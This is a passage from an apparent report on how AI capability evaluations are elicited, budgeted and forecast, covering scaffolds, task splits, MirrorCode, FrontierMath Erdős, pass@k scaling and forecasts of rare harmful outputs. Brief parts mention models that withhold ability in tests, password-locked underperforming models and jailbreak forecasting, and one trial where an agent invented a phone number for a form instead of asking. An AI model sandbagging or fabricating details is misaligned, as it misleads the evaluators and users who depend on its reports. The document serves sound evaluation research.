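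OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scores tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. Sol completed all six levels of one game with OpenAI's scaffold, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. The 99.9% score is a better measure of what Astra can do, because OpenAI's customers can also let the model keep its reasoning. Many reports, including one by TNW, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in the standard scaffold. Astra, the newer model, scored 55 points more than Sol in that scaffold, and changing the scaffold added another 37 points to Astra's score.

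METR's results are compatible with ARC Prize's. In METR's ReAct loop, an agent already sees its previous actions and their results, so Claude Code had no obvious fault to correct. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded information that Astra could have used. A new scaffold probably helps most when the old one is limiting the model's performance, and testers can't tell from the score alone whether it is.

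The choice of scaffold can also change the cost much more than the score. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports on a $22,000 sweep in which Exgentic ran many agent configurations on identical tasks. The most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest, which the article treats as evidence that the scaffold is a major cause of differences in cost. But this ratio depends on which configurations are in the sweep, and a single wasteful one can make it much larger.

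Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On a test of web browsing, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the saving came from the scaffold.

### How to run a sound experiment

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, asks researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot. They must also keep test data out of tuning and report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and notes that methods often work on one model or task but not on another.

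More detailed advice on dividing up the tasks comes from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, in International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends three sets with no tasks in common:

| Set | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Watching how the model behaves and trying things by hand |
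| Tuning | 70% to 80% of tasks | Comparing prompts, settings and tools |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of tasks | Measuring the final score once, after tuning |

The network calls tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It can happen by accident. According to Hugging Face, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed a scaffold for a customer-service benchmark in December 2025 after finding leaked data in it. Related tasks also need to be kept in the same set, either for tuning or for final scoring. If a tester tunes a scaffold on a small crossword and evaluates it on a larger one, a trick that works only for crosswords will look like a general improvement.

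The recommended split leaves few tasks for the final test when a benchmark is small. A quarter of AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, for example, is about 18. With one run per task and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of 10 points. Repeated runs help, but they can't make 18 tasks representative. The network accepts that the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentage split.

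Separate evaluation tasks also keep luck from inflating the reported score. Suppose that a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 tuning tasks, and that every prompt gives the agent a 40% chance of solving each task. The best of the 20 will score about 53% on average, by chance, but will score about 40% on new tasks. The tester should therefore choose one prompt before opening the evaluation set and report only that prompt's score on the evaluation set.

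A tester who wants to compare all 20 prompts with the baseline on the evaluation set needs a stricter significance threshold. With the usual 5% threshold and independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless prompts will appear to work. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, to 0.25% each, lowers that chance to about 5%.

The network recommends that testers record which settings they tried, which they dropped and why. To measure the effect of effort, testers should also record the hours of work, the number of variants and the money spent on tuning. They can then plot the score on the evaluation tasks against effort, as AISI plots scores against tokens. It is safer to save each version of the set-up and run them all on the evaluation tasks at the end, because checking the score every day would gradually turn those tasks into tuning tasks.

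The network says that testers comparing models should always score them the same way, but can use different prompts when the aim is to find the best each model can do. The testers then need to work about equally hard on every model. In its 2024 study, METR did most of the work on the GPT-4 agents and transferred the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have made the gap between the models look too large.

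### In-house teams and open contests

Developers and institutes with special access do most of the elicitation for safety tests. They can work on a model before its release, and may be able to turn off its safeguards or fine-tune it in ways the public can't. But people who work together tend to share habits, so they may all overlook the same improvement.

A crowdsourced effort, such as an open contest with a prize, brings in people with different ideas. If a large improvement exists and each team has a 20% chance of finding it, at least one of ten independent teams will find it about 89% of the time. Real contestants are not fully independent, because many will start from the same public scaffolds.

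Contests also have drawbacks. Outsiders usually can't use a model until it is on sale, so contest results come too late to influence the decision to release it. If a public leaderboard shows results on the final tasks, hundreds of entrants can tune to those tasks, and the winner may just be the luckiest. If the contest tests a dangerous capability, the organisers would also have to stop the winning method from spreading.

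The incentives also differ. OpenAI had good reason to find out why its models did badly on ARC-AGI-3, since a high score is good publicity, and it knew how its models handle reasoning between requests. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities may prefer a low score, which makes the model easier to release. Contestants competing for a prize want the highest score they can get. It works best to have an in-house team test the model before release and then hold a contest to find out how much that team missed.

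### When testers have tried hard enough

Under METR's guidelines, testers decide when to stop elicitation by looking at the failures that remain. Some failures are unrelated to ability, such as a refusal, a crashed tool or an agent that waits for a user who isn't there. METR calls these spurious and asks testers to correct them even in the final test, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success. Other failures reflect a real weakness, such as faulty reasoning about a technical idea. Testers should try to reduce these on the development tasks and accept those that remain in the final test.

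Some fixes improve performance on one task but reduce it on another. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. METR lets testers either correct such failures in the final test or find a reasonable compromise during development and leave the remaining failures uncorrected.

Testers can stop developing the set-up once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure, or once they have dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and don't expect another team to do so. Ideally, a second team tries to improve the score.

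By this standard, METR's comparison with Codex and Claude Code was arguably unfinished. The agents talked to a user who didn't exist, which is close to METR's own examples of spurious failures, and METR thought extra prompting might make them moderately better. METR corrected other faults, such as scoring software that rejected right answers because of stray spaces. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them.

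When a model's score stops rising with more elicitation effort, this shows only that the methods tried have stopped helping. A different method could still raise it. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, a tester could have turned Astra's reasoning effort up to the maximum and reached 62.7%, but letting the model keep its reasoning would have added more than 30 points. Testers may therefore learn more about a model's limits from one day spent on a different kind of change than from ten more days of work on the prompt.

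Testers can check their elicitation methods on a model whose abilities they already know. METR suggests using an older model, or one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers can't recover the hidden ability without the password, they have little reason to trust a low score from the same methods on a new model. A model might also withhold ability in tests of its own accord, and then a low score could be misleading however hard the testers worked.

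Because later improvements are hard to rule out, METR wants testers to add a safety margin to their results and to check afterwards whether it was large enough. If a team measures 40%, allows for a rise to 55%, and users reach 60% with the same model a year later, the margin was too small and the team has a reason to allow for more next time.

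## Reports from very large budgets and from everyday use

The largest budget in AISI's own experiments was 100 million tokens. A few researchers have used far more in single runs, but nobody can afford thousands of runs at those prices, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. One success proves that a result is possible at a certain price. How much more it proves depends on the task, what help people gave, how the answer was checked and how many other attempts failed.

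### Rebuilding a program without its source code

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code. It can read the documentation and run the original program any number of times. The new version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. The agent has no internet access and works without human help. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

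In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have stopped this run at 4% of its final cost. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. AISI notes that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that earlier models could not.

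Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree without AI. At $150 an hour, that work would cost $12,000 to $102,000, or roughly 50 to 400 times what the agent cost. The comparison is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of human time whose upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

Gotree also fails under the benchmark's rule that a program must pass every test. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed an unusual case in a command for editing dates. That is close enough for most purposes, so a success rate can depend heavily on the pass mark. This dependence may also explain why accounts of the hardest programs differ. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on all of the largest tasks, while the MirrorCode paper counts some programs larger than gotree among the successes.

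Clark's *Import AI 466* (2026) quotes the paper's totals. Of the 25 programs, 17 (68%) had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The 68% figure is based on the best run from any model. Opus 4.7, the best single model, had a solve rate of 56%.

All but three of the programs are public, and the models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had partly memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the results, though it may have helped with some.

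### Open problems at $300 each

Open problems in mathematics have no known answers to check a model's work against, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) required proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one without human guidance, in a single attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours.

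GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

An accounting problem accidentally showed how Astra would score with a higher spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged for its tokens at an older model's rates. Attempts that seemed to reach $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a third solution, which had cost $405. Astra's score was two with a limit of $300 and three with a limit of about $550. The correction is imperfect because Astra was shown too high a remaining budget and might have worked differently with the right figure.

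Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different set-ups. Including the benchmark run, Astra resolved five problems at least once:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem resolved. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. If Epoch AI had published only the cheapest success for each problem, readers would have seen five important results that cost about $1,600 in total.

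Most announcements of this kind risk leaving readers unable to work out a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Zvi makes a similar point in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* about the $2,000 price given for some of Astra's earlier results, which excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

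The problems also differ widely in difficulty, which the average cost doesn't show. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. But problem 74 cost an average of $159 to solve and never needed a second attempt, while 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions. Those failures are weak evidence about any one problem, since each got only two to five attempts. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

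A failure may also reflect the difficulty of writing the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. The number of solved problems has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The earlier failures therefore don't show the limit of what AI could do with other methods or more compute.

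### Chance of success on the unit-distance problem

The 18-page proof came from an OpenAI model in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points lie on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, so that it is at most *n* to the power 1 + *o*(1), where *o*(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The model found arrangements with at least

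$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proofs. OpenAI says the model solved the problem autonomously when the company tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI didn't state in its announcement how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve.

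After the check, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. METR describes the resulting chart as the probability of solving this one problem, plotted against compute. Such a chart is much more informative than the original success because it shows whether the first proof was a fluke and can help someone decide how to divide a compute budget. For example, if an attempt hypothetically succeeded 5% of the time at one level of compute and 50% at five times that level, five short attempts would have a 23% chance of producing at least one proof, so one long attempt would be the better use of the same compute.

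But OpenAI drew the chart for this problem because a model had already solved it, so the problem isn't typical, even though fresh runs remove the luck in the first success. On Bloom's 68 problems, chosen before anyone knew which a model could solve, most of Astra's curves would have stayed at zero across the budgets Epoch AI tried.

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to the companion paper, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that AI systems can keep working in difficult territory for longer than mathematicians can without becoming overwhelmed. If he is right, extra compute should help most with problems that people gave up on because the promising approaches were too tedious to pursue.

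Verifying a proof doesn't show that it is new. In 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* recounts that the model had found solutions in existing papers. Bloom's website listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

### The case for studying a few long tasks

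Kapoor warned in a 2024 paper that chasing accuracy encourages unlimited spending, and later joined a larger group in defending expensive tests of single tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues for long tasks in realistic settings, few enough that researchers can read the agent's logs closely. People may step in when something unrelated to the agent's ability blocks it. An evaluation doesn't need all these features, and the group counts MirrorCode as an example even though it runs in a closed environment.

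This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the two papers have different aims. The 2024 paper compared agent designs, while the new one aims to find the most an agent can do, to give companies and governments some warning before the ability becomes cheap and common. Measuring average performance requires large samples, but a few well-funded attempts may be enough to show that something is possible. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have agents write a C compiler, an experiment too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

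The group also argues that benchmarks can either overstate or understate ability. Developers can train on any task that is precise enough to score automatically, which can push scores above real ability. A capable agent can also fail a benchmark task because a website requires users to prove they are human.

As a first trial, the group had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 create a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write and submit the app, including filling in Apple's forms, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent forgot where it had stored its login details.

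The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, it found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A reader who saw only the total would greatly overestimate what it costs an agent to make an app. In the group's survey of similar projects, costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and had no clear relationship to the difficulty of the task.

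Apple's approval was a weak check on quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing. Close reading of the logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, a problem that a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

One published app can't show how often the agent would succeed. The group acknowledges this and recommends also reporting success rates for a given budget where researchers can afford to measure them. The human help also makes the result harder to interpret, because the researchers could have reported a fully autonomous success if they had counted the forgotten login as a crash.

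### What people let agents do

Records of ordinary use cover far more runs, but the users aren't trying to find the agent's limits. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The gotree run lasted 20 times as long, and the 19-day run about 650 times as long.

Turns are short largely because of what people ask for, so the median turn of 45 seconds may be a complete success. One job can also take many turns. Thirty turns of 45 seconds add up to about 22 minutes of agent time. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, that equals more than two and a half hours of human work, which METR would count as a single task of that length.

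These figures can also change when different people use an agent. If new customers who want only quick fixes double the number of turns, the share of turns longer than 42 minutes halves, to one in two thousand, even though the agent is as capable as before. Turn lengths show how long people are willing to leave an agent alone with the work they have, but not whether it does that work well.

OpenAI's records of its own research tasks are closer to a benchmark because they include success rates by task length. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes of human time from OpenAI's chart. Even the lowest estimate for rebuilding gotree, two 40-hour weeks, is 300 times as long.

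The two figures can both be right, because the gotree result needed only one good run rather than an 80% success rate. In MirrorCode, the agent also has a finished program to copy and tests that measure how close its version is. Research tasks can be ambiguous, and the 16-minute figure is based on staff who already know the code.

Staff may also give agents harder tasks as models improve. Suppose that in June they give an agent only routine 15-minute tasks, and it succeeds at 80% of them. By October a better model succeeds at 95% of those tasks, so staff also start giving it an equal number of harder 15-minute tasks, where it succeeds 65% of the time. Its overall success rate is still 80%, so the horizon appears unchanged. If OpenAI's mix of tasks changed this way, that could explain some of the slow growth that Naam found between June and October 2026. Running each new model on the same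 tasks with the same budget would show how much it explains.

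## Predicting expensive results from cheaper runs

The main expense in drawing capability curves is doing enough long runs on enough tasks for every new model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many agents with shared software, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face. Each run cost under $2, but the total covered only one attempt at each task. Eight attempts per task would have cost about $320,000.

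Some benchmarks cost far more per run. Running one leading model on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829. A full PaperBench evaluation of one agent costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for the AI model that grades the work. Eight repeats would cost over $75,000. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers also now get far less time to study a model before its release.

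Researchers made older question-and-answer benchmarks cheaper to run by dropping most of the questions. The tinyBenchmarks project cut a set of 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%. The reductions for agent benchmarks are much smaller. One method keeps only the tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and roughly preserves the ranking. But this method is poorly suited to measuring how capability changes with budget, because it drops the tasks that no agent has solved yet, and agents might solve some of those with a larger budget.

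### How abrupt tasks add up to a smooth curve

On some agent benchmarks, the share of tasks solved rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the token budget. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain this by looking at one task at a time. An agent tends to solve a given task within a fairly narrow range of token counts, so its success rate on that task follows an S-shaped curve. One way to write such a curve for task *j* is

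$$F_j(t)=\frac{r_j}{1+e^{-(\ln t-m_j)/w_j}}$$

Here *r* is the highest success rate the agent reaches on the task, *m* is the logarithm of the token count at the midpoint of the rise, and *w* is the width of the rise. The benchmark's curve is the average of these curves over all tasks.

Suppose a test has 90 tasks, with midpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and the agent always solves a task if it has enough tokens. With each tenfold increase in budget, the agent solves another 30 tasks, so the score climbs steadily by about 33 points, even though each task switches abruptly from failure to success. If the 30 hardest tasks all needed more than 100 million tokens, the score would instead stay flat at 67% between 10 million and 100 million. The slope therefore depends on which tasks the designers chose as well as on the agent. *EdgeBench* (2026)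 derives a related result for agents that learn from their environment over time, whose jagged curves for single tasks average out to one smooth S-shape if the tasks have similar enough midpoints and speeds.

Jorgensen and colleagues justify the S-shape with a random-walk model, in which the agent moves towards a solution in noisy steps. Over many steps good and bad luck partly cancel out, so successful runs need similar numbers of tokens. The number of independent retries needed is much less predictable. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, the unluckiest tenth of users need at least 22 times as many attempts as the luckiest tenth.

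This difference determines how much a tester can learn from a short run. Suppose the tester can use only a twentieth of the tokens that the median success takes. With independent retries, the tester has a 3% chance of seeing a success, so a few hundred such runs would give a usable estimate. On a long task where the slowest tenth of successes need only four times as many tokens as the fastest tenth, the chance is practically zero, and the tester would see only failures. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will have to keep making longer runs.

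### What 20 short runs can show

Short runs are still useful for comparing models. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation runs each of 107 tasks five times with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens in total. The shorter runs used less than a thousandth of that limit if there were 20 in total, or about 8% if there were 20 for every task.

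They used a Bayesian fit, which starts with a range of plausible curves and narrows it as results come in. A fit of this kind doesn't treat a run that reaches the cut-off as a failure at every budget, only as evidence that the agent needed more than 1 million tokens. The probability of the observed results is then

$$L=\prod_{\text{solved}} f_j(t_i)\prod_{\text{cut off}}\left[1-F_j(10^6)\right]$$

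where *f* is the slope of *F* and *tᵢ* is the number of tokens that run *i* needed. If a new model solves a task with 200,000 tokens and its predecessor needed 600,000, this is evidence of a better model even though both runs count as successes.

Predicting the new model's score at 50 million tokens is harder, because new models solve tasks that no earlier model could, and Jorgensen and colleagues found these tasks hard to predict. Suppose a new model needs half as many tokens as its predecessor on familiar tasks and also solves 15 of the 107 tasks for the first time, using over 10 million tokens on each. Short runs would show the saving in tokens but miss the 15 new tasks, which add 14 points to the score. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, so testers should expect short runs to miss some newly solvable tasks.

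### Forecasting the effect of many attempts

Independent attempts are easier to forecast. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues gave models thousands of attempts at mathematics and coding problems in *Large Language Monkeys*. As *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* recounts, the average success rate after *k* attempts followed a regular formula:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

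Once most tasks are solved, the left side is close to the share still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor. Another team found the same pattern for jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

The chance of failing any one task *k* times in a row falls exponentially with *k*, but the average across tasks falls much more slowly because the hard tasks remain after the easy ones are solved. After *k* attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with success rates below about 1/*k*, so progress depends on how many tasks are that hard. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share unsolved is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000.

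More generally, the formula holds for large *k* when the density of tasks with success rate *p* is proportional to *p* to the power *b* − 1 near zero. With *b* = 0.1, many tasks have success rates near zero, and when *k* is large, each tenfold increase in attempts solves only about a fifth of the remaining tasks. The formula fails when there are no very hard tasks. In one test, for example, every jailbreak prompt worked on Meta's Llama 3 8B within the permitted attempts, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

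A forecast therefore depends on the hardest tasks, and a few runs reveal very little about any one of them:

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 runs | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | over 99.9% |

Ten failures are compatible with all of these rates, so a forecaster has to use the results on other tasks to narrow them down. Suppose 100 tasks get ten runs each and 30 of them have no successes. If another 25 tasks have just one or two successes, low but nonzero success rates seem to be common, and many of the 30 are probably hard but solvable. If instead the other 70 tasks all have five or more successes, most of the 30 may be impossible for the agent.

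### Better estimators

The simplest forecast fits a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales, to the results for small numbers of attempts. This forecast can be very inaccurate. Suppose 90% of tasks have success rates per attempt spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% have a success rate of 1 in 10,000. Fitting the power law to the results for 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 98.7% of tasks will be solved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 90.9%. The forecast is too high because the early results mostly reflect the easier tasks.

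*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* instead estimates the distribution of success rates by sorting tasks into bins, including one for tasks with no observed successes. On synthetic data, this reduced the relative error in the exponent *b* about tenfold compared with fitting a line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the bins give too much weight to very hard tasks, which makes forecasts for large *k* too low. They replaced the bins with a formula for the raw counts. If success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*, the probability of *s* successes in *n* attempts at a task is

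$$\Pr(s)=\binom{n}{s}\frac{B(s+\alpha,\;n-s+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. They choose the *α* and *β* that make the observed counts most probable, then calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution.

Kazdan and colleagues also give harder tasks more attempts. The next attempt always goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. Once an easy task has been solved, it gets no more attempts until every other task has been solved too. This helps distinguish impossible tasks from merely hard ones.

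In one synthetic test, they used 256 attempts at 64 tasks to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts per task. Taking the square root of their mean squared errors gives these typical errors:

| Method | Equal attempts per task | More attempts on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta distribution fitted to counts | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

This test overstates how well the new method works. The true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is one of the shapes a Beta distribution can take. Almost all such tasks are solved within 1,000 attempts, so guessing 100% would have given a typical error of no more than about 0.3 points.

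The tests on real data are more convincing. They use 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 128 problems or prompts from sets covering mathematics, programming and jailbreaks. Kazdan and colleagues report that their forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and that for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods. A tenfold reduction in mean squared error cuts the typical error by about two-thirds. The researchers checked the forecasts against all the recorded attempts, including the ones used to make the forecasts, which were under 1% of the data.

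Fitting a line did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%. This may be partly because the line, as written in the paper, models the success rate itself as a power of *k*. The formula from *Large Language Monkeys* can't exceed 100%, so it would have been a fairer comparison.

The method also assumes that attempts are independent and each task's success rate stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from failed attempts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the data are too sparse to test forecasts for success rates much below 1 in 10,000.

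### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

A test that finds no harmful outputs usually doesn't measure how close each prompt came to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this and uses it to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence, even if it would almost never do so in a test.

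For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. They then measured how likely four Anthropic models were to give specific harmful information in reply. Their forecast concerns the worst prompt, meaning the one most likely to get that information. If *pₙ* is the worst prompt's probability among *n* prompts, they assume that

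$$-\ln p_n\approx c\,n^{-d}$$

and estimate *c* and *d* from the ten worst prompts in the test. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The formula then predicts about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this by forecasting from 100 to 1,000 prompts what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts in the test:

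| | Worst prompts only | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a power of ten | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The lower share of underestimates matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts based on the worst prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. A developer still shouldn't rely on any single forecast. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000.

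These errors are much larger than those for pass@k, partly because they concern one extreme prompt, whereas pass@k averages over many tasks. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, so the method could miss the danger from someone who reads each refusal and writes a better prompt.

### Projecting risk to larger budgets

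*Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (Cerruti, May 2026) proposes that safety tests estimate what attackers could do with more compute than the testers used. An attacker may generate many versions of a prompt, improve them with another model and use more compute when the expected gain justifies it. Cerruti wants risk estimates for several levels of effort and a statement of the conditions under which each safety claim holds. Noam Brown similarly proposes that safety frameworks account for high compute use, but Cerruti puts more emphasis on how attackers would use it.

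Stating a test's conditions is easy and would help. A developer could report that no attack succeeded with up to 10 million tokens per task, instead of calling the model safe. Projecting that result to 100 million tokens is much harder. The methods of Kazdan, Jones and their colleagues don't cover attackers who adapt, and short agent runs can't be used to predict which tasks the agent will first solve with ten times the budget. A projection for a capable attacker therefore needs a wide uncertainty range, and preferably a few long runs to check it.

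### Minimum informative budgets

To determine how long those runs need to be, AISI is working to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the number of tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with more compute. In a hypothetical example, a model can solve 30 of 71 tasks with 1 million tokens, 47 with 10 million, and 52 with 20 million or 50 million. The minimum informative budget would be about 20 million tokens. The average score might still rise beyond that point as the model solved the same 52 tasks more reliably, but a test with 20 million tokens would show which tasks it could solve.

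The tester had to pay for runs of 50 million tokens to find this out, so any saving comes in later tests. A newer model may solve harder tasks with a larger budget, which would make the old minimum too low. Testers could check this by giving each new model a few long runs on the unsolved tasks. AISI is also developing methods to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, but it still lists whether this can work as an open question.

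Reach can also stop rising for a while and then start again. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who compared 5, 10 and 20 million might have concluded that 5 million was enough. AISI found that tasks that take humans longer also need more tokens, which partly guards against this mistake. If tasks that take humans two or three hours need several million tokens, a tester should expect a 20-hour attack to need tens of millions.

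## Misuse risk for actors with different time, money and skill

A capability curve shows how often a system succeeds at each budget. To estimate misuse risk from this curve, an assessor also has to decide who would spend the money, over what period and to cause what harm.

### What a risk estimate has to specify

One way to combine these factors is to divide potential misusers into groups and add up the damage that AI would enable each group to do in a given period:

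$$R=\sum_a n_a\left[p_a(b_a)-p_a^0\right]H_a$$

For group *a*, *n* is the number of attempts in the period, *p*(*b*) is the success rate with AI at the budget *b* that the group can afford, *p*⁰ is the success rate without AI, and *H* is the damage from one success. The difference between the two success rates is the uplift. The numbers below are invented and cover one year:

| Group and budget per attempt | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Damage per success | Added damage |
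|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, $100 | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | $1 million | $0.9 million |
| Criminal groups, $10,000 | 500 | 10% | 15% | $1 million | $25 million |
| State agencies, $1 million | 10 | 60% | 62% | $100 million | $20 million |

AI makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed, yet they add the least damage. But if a single success by a novice could cause $1 billion of damage, for example by starting an epidemic, novices would add $900 million and account for most of the total. An assessor who reported only the tenfold uplift would not show which case applied.

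Capability tests provide evidence only about the "success with AI" column, and they cover only part of what success requires. Someone attacking a real company also has to get past the model's safeguards and the company's defences, and someone trying to make a biological weapon also has to obtain materials and do careful work by hand.

### When the token limit decides the outcome

The token budget used in testing can determine whether a developer adds safeguards to a model. In an illustration from AISI, a model might score 5% on cyber tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A developer that had promised to add safeguards to any model that solves at least 20% of the tasks would add them to this one only if it tested with the larger budget.

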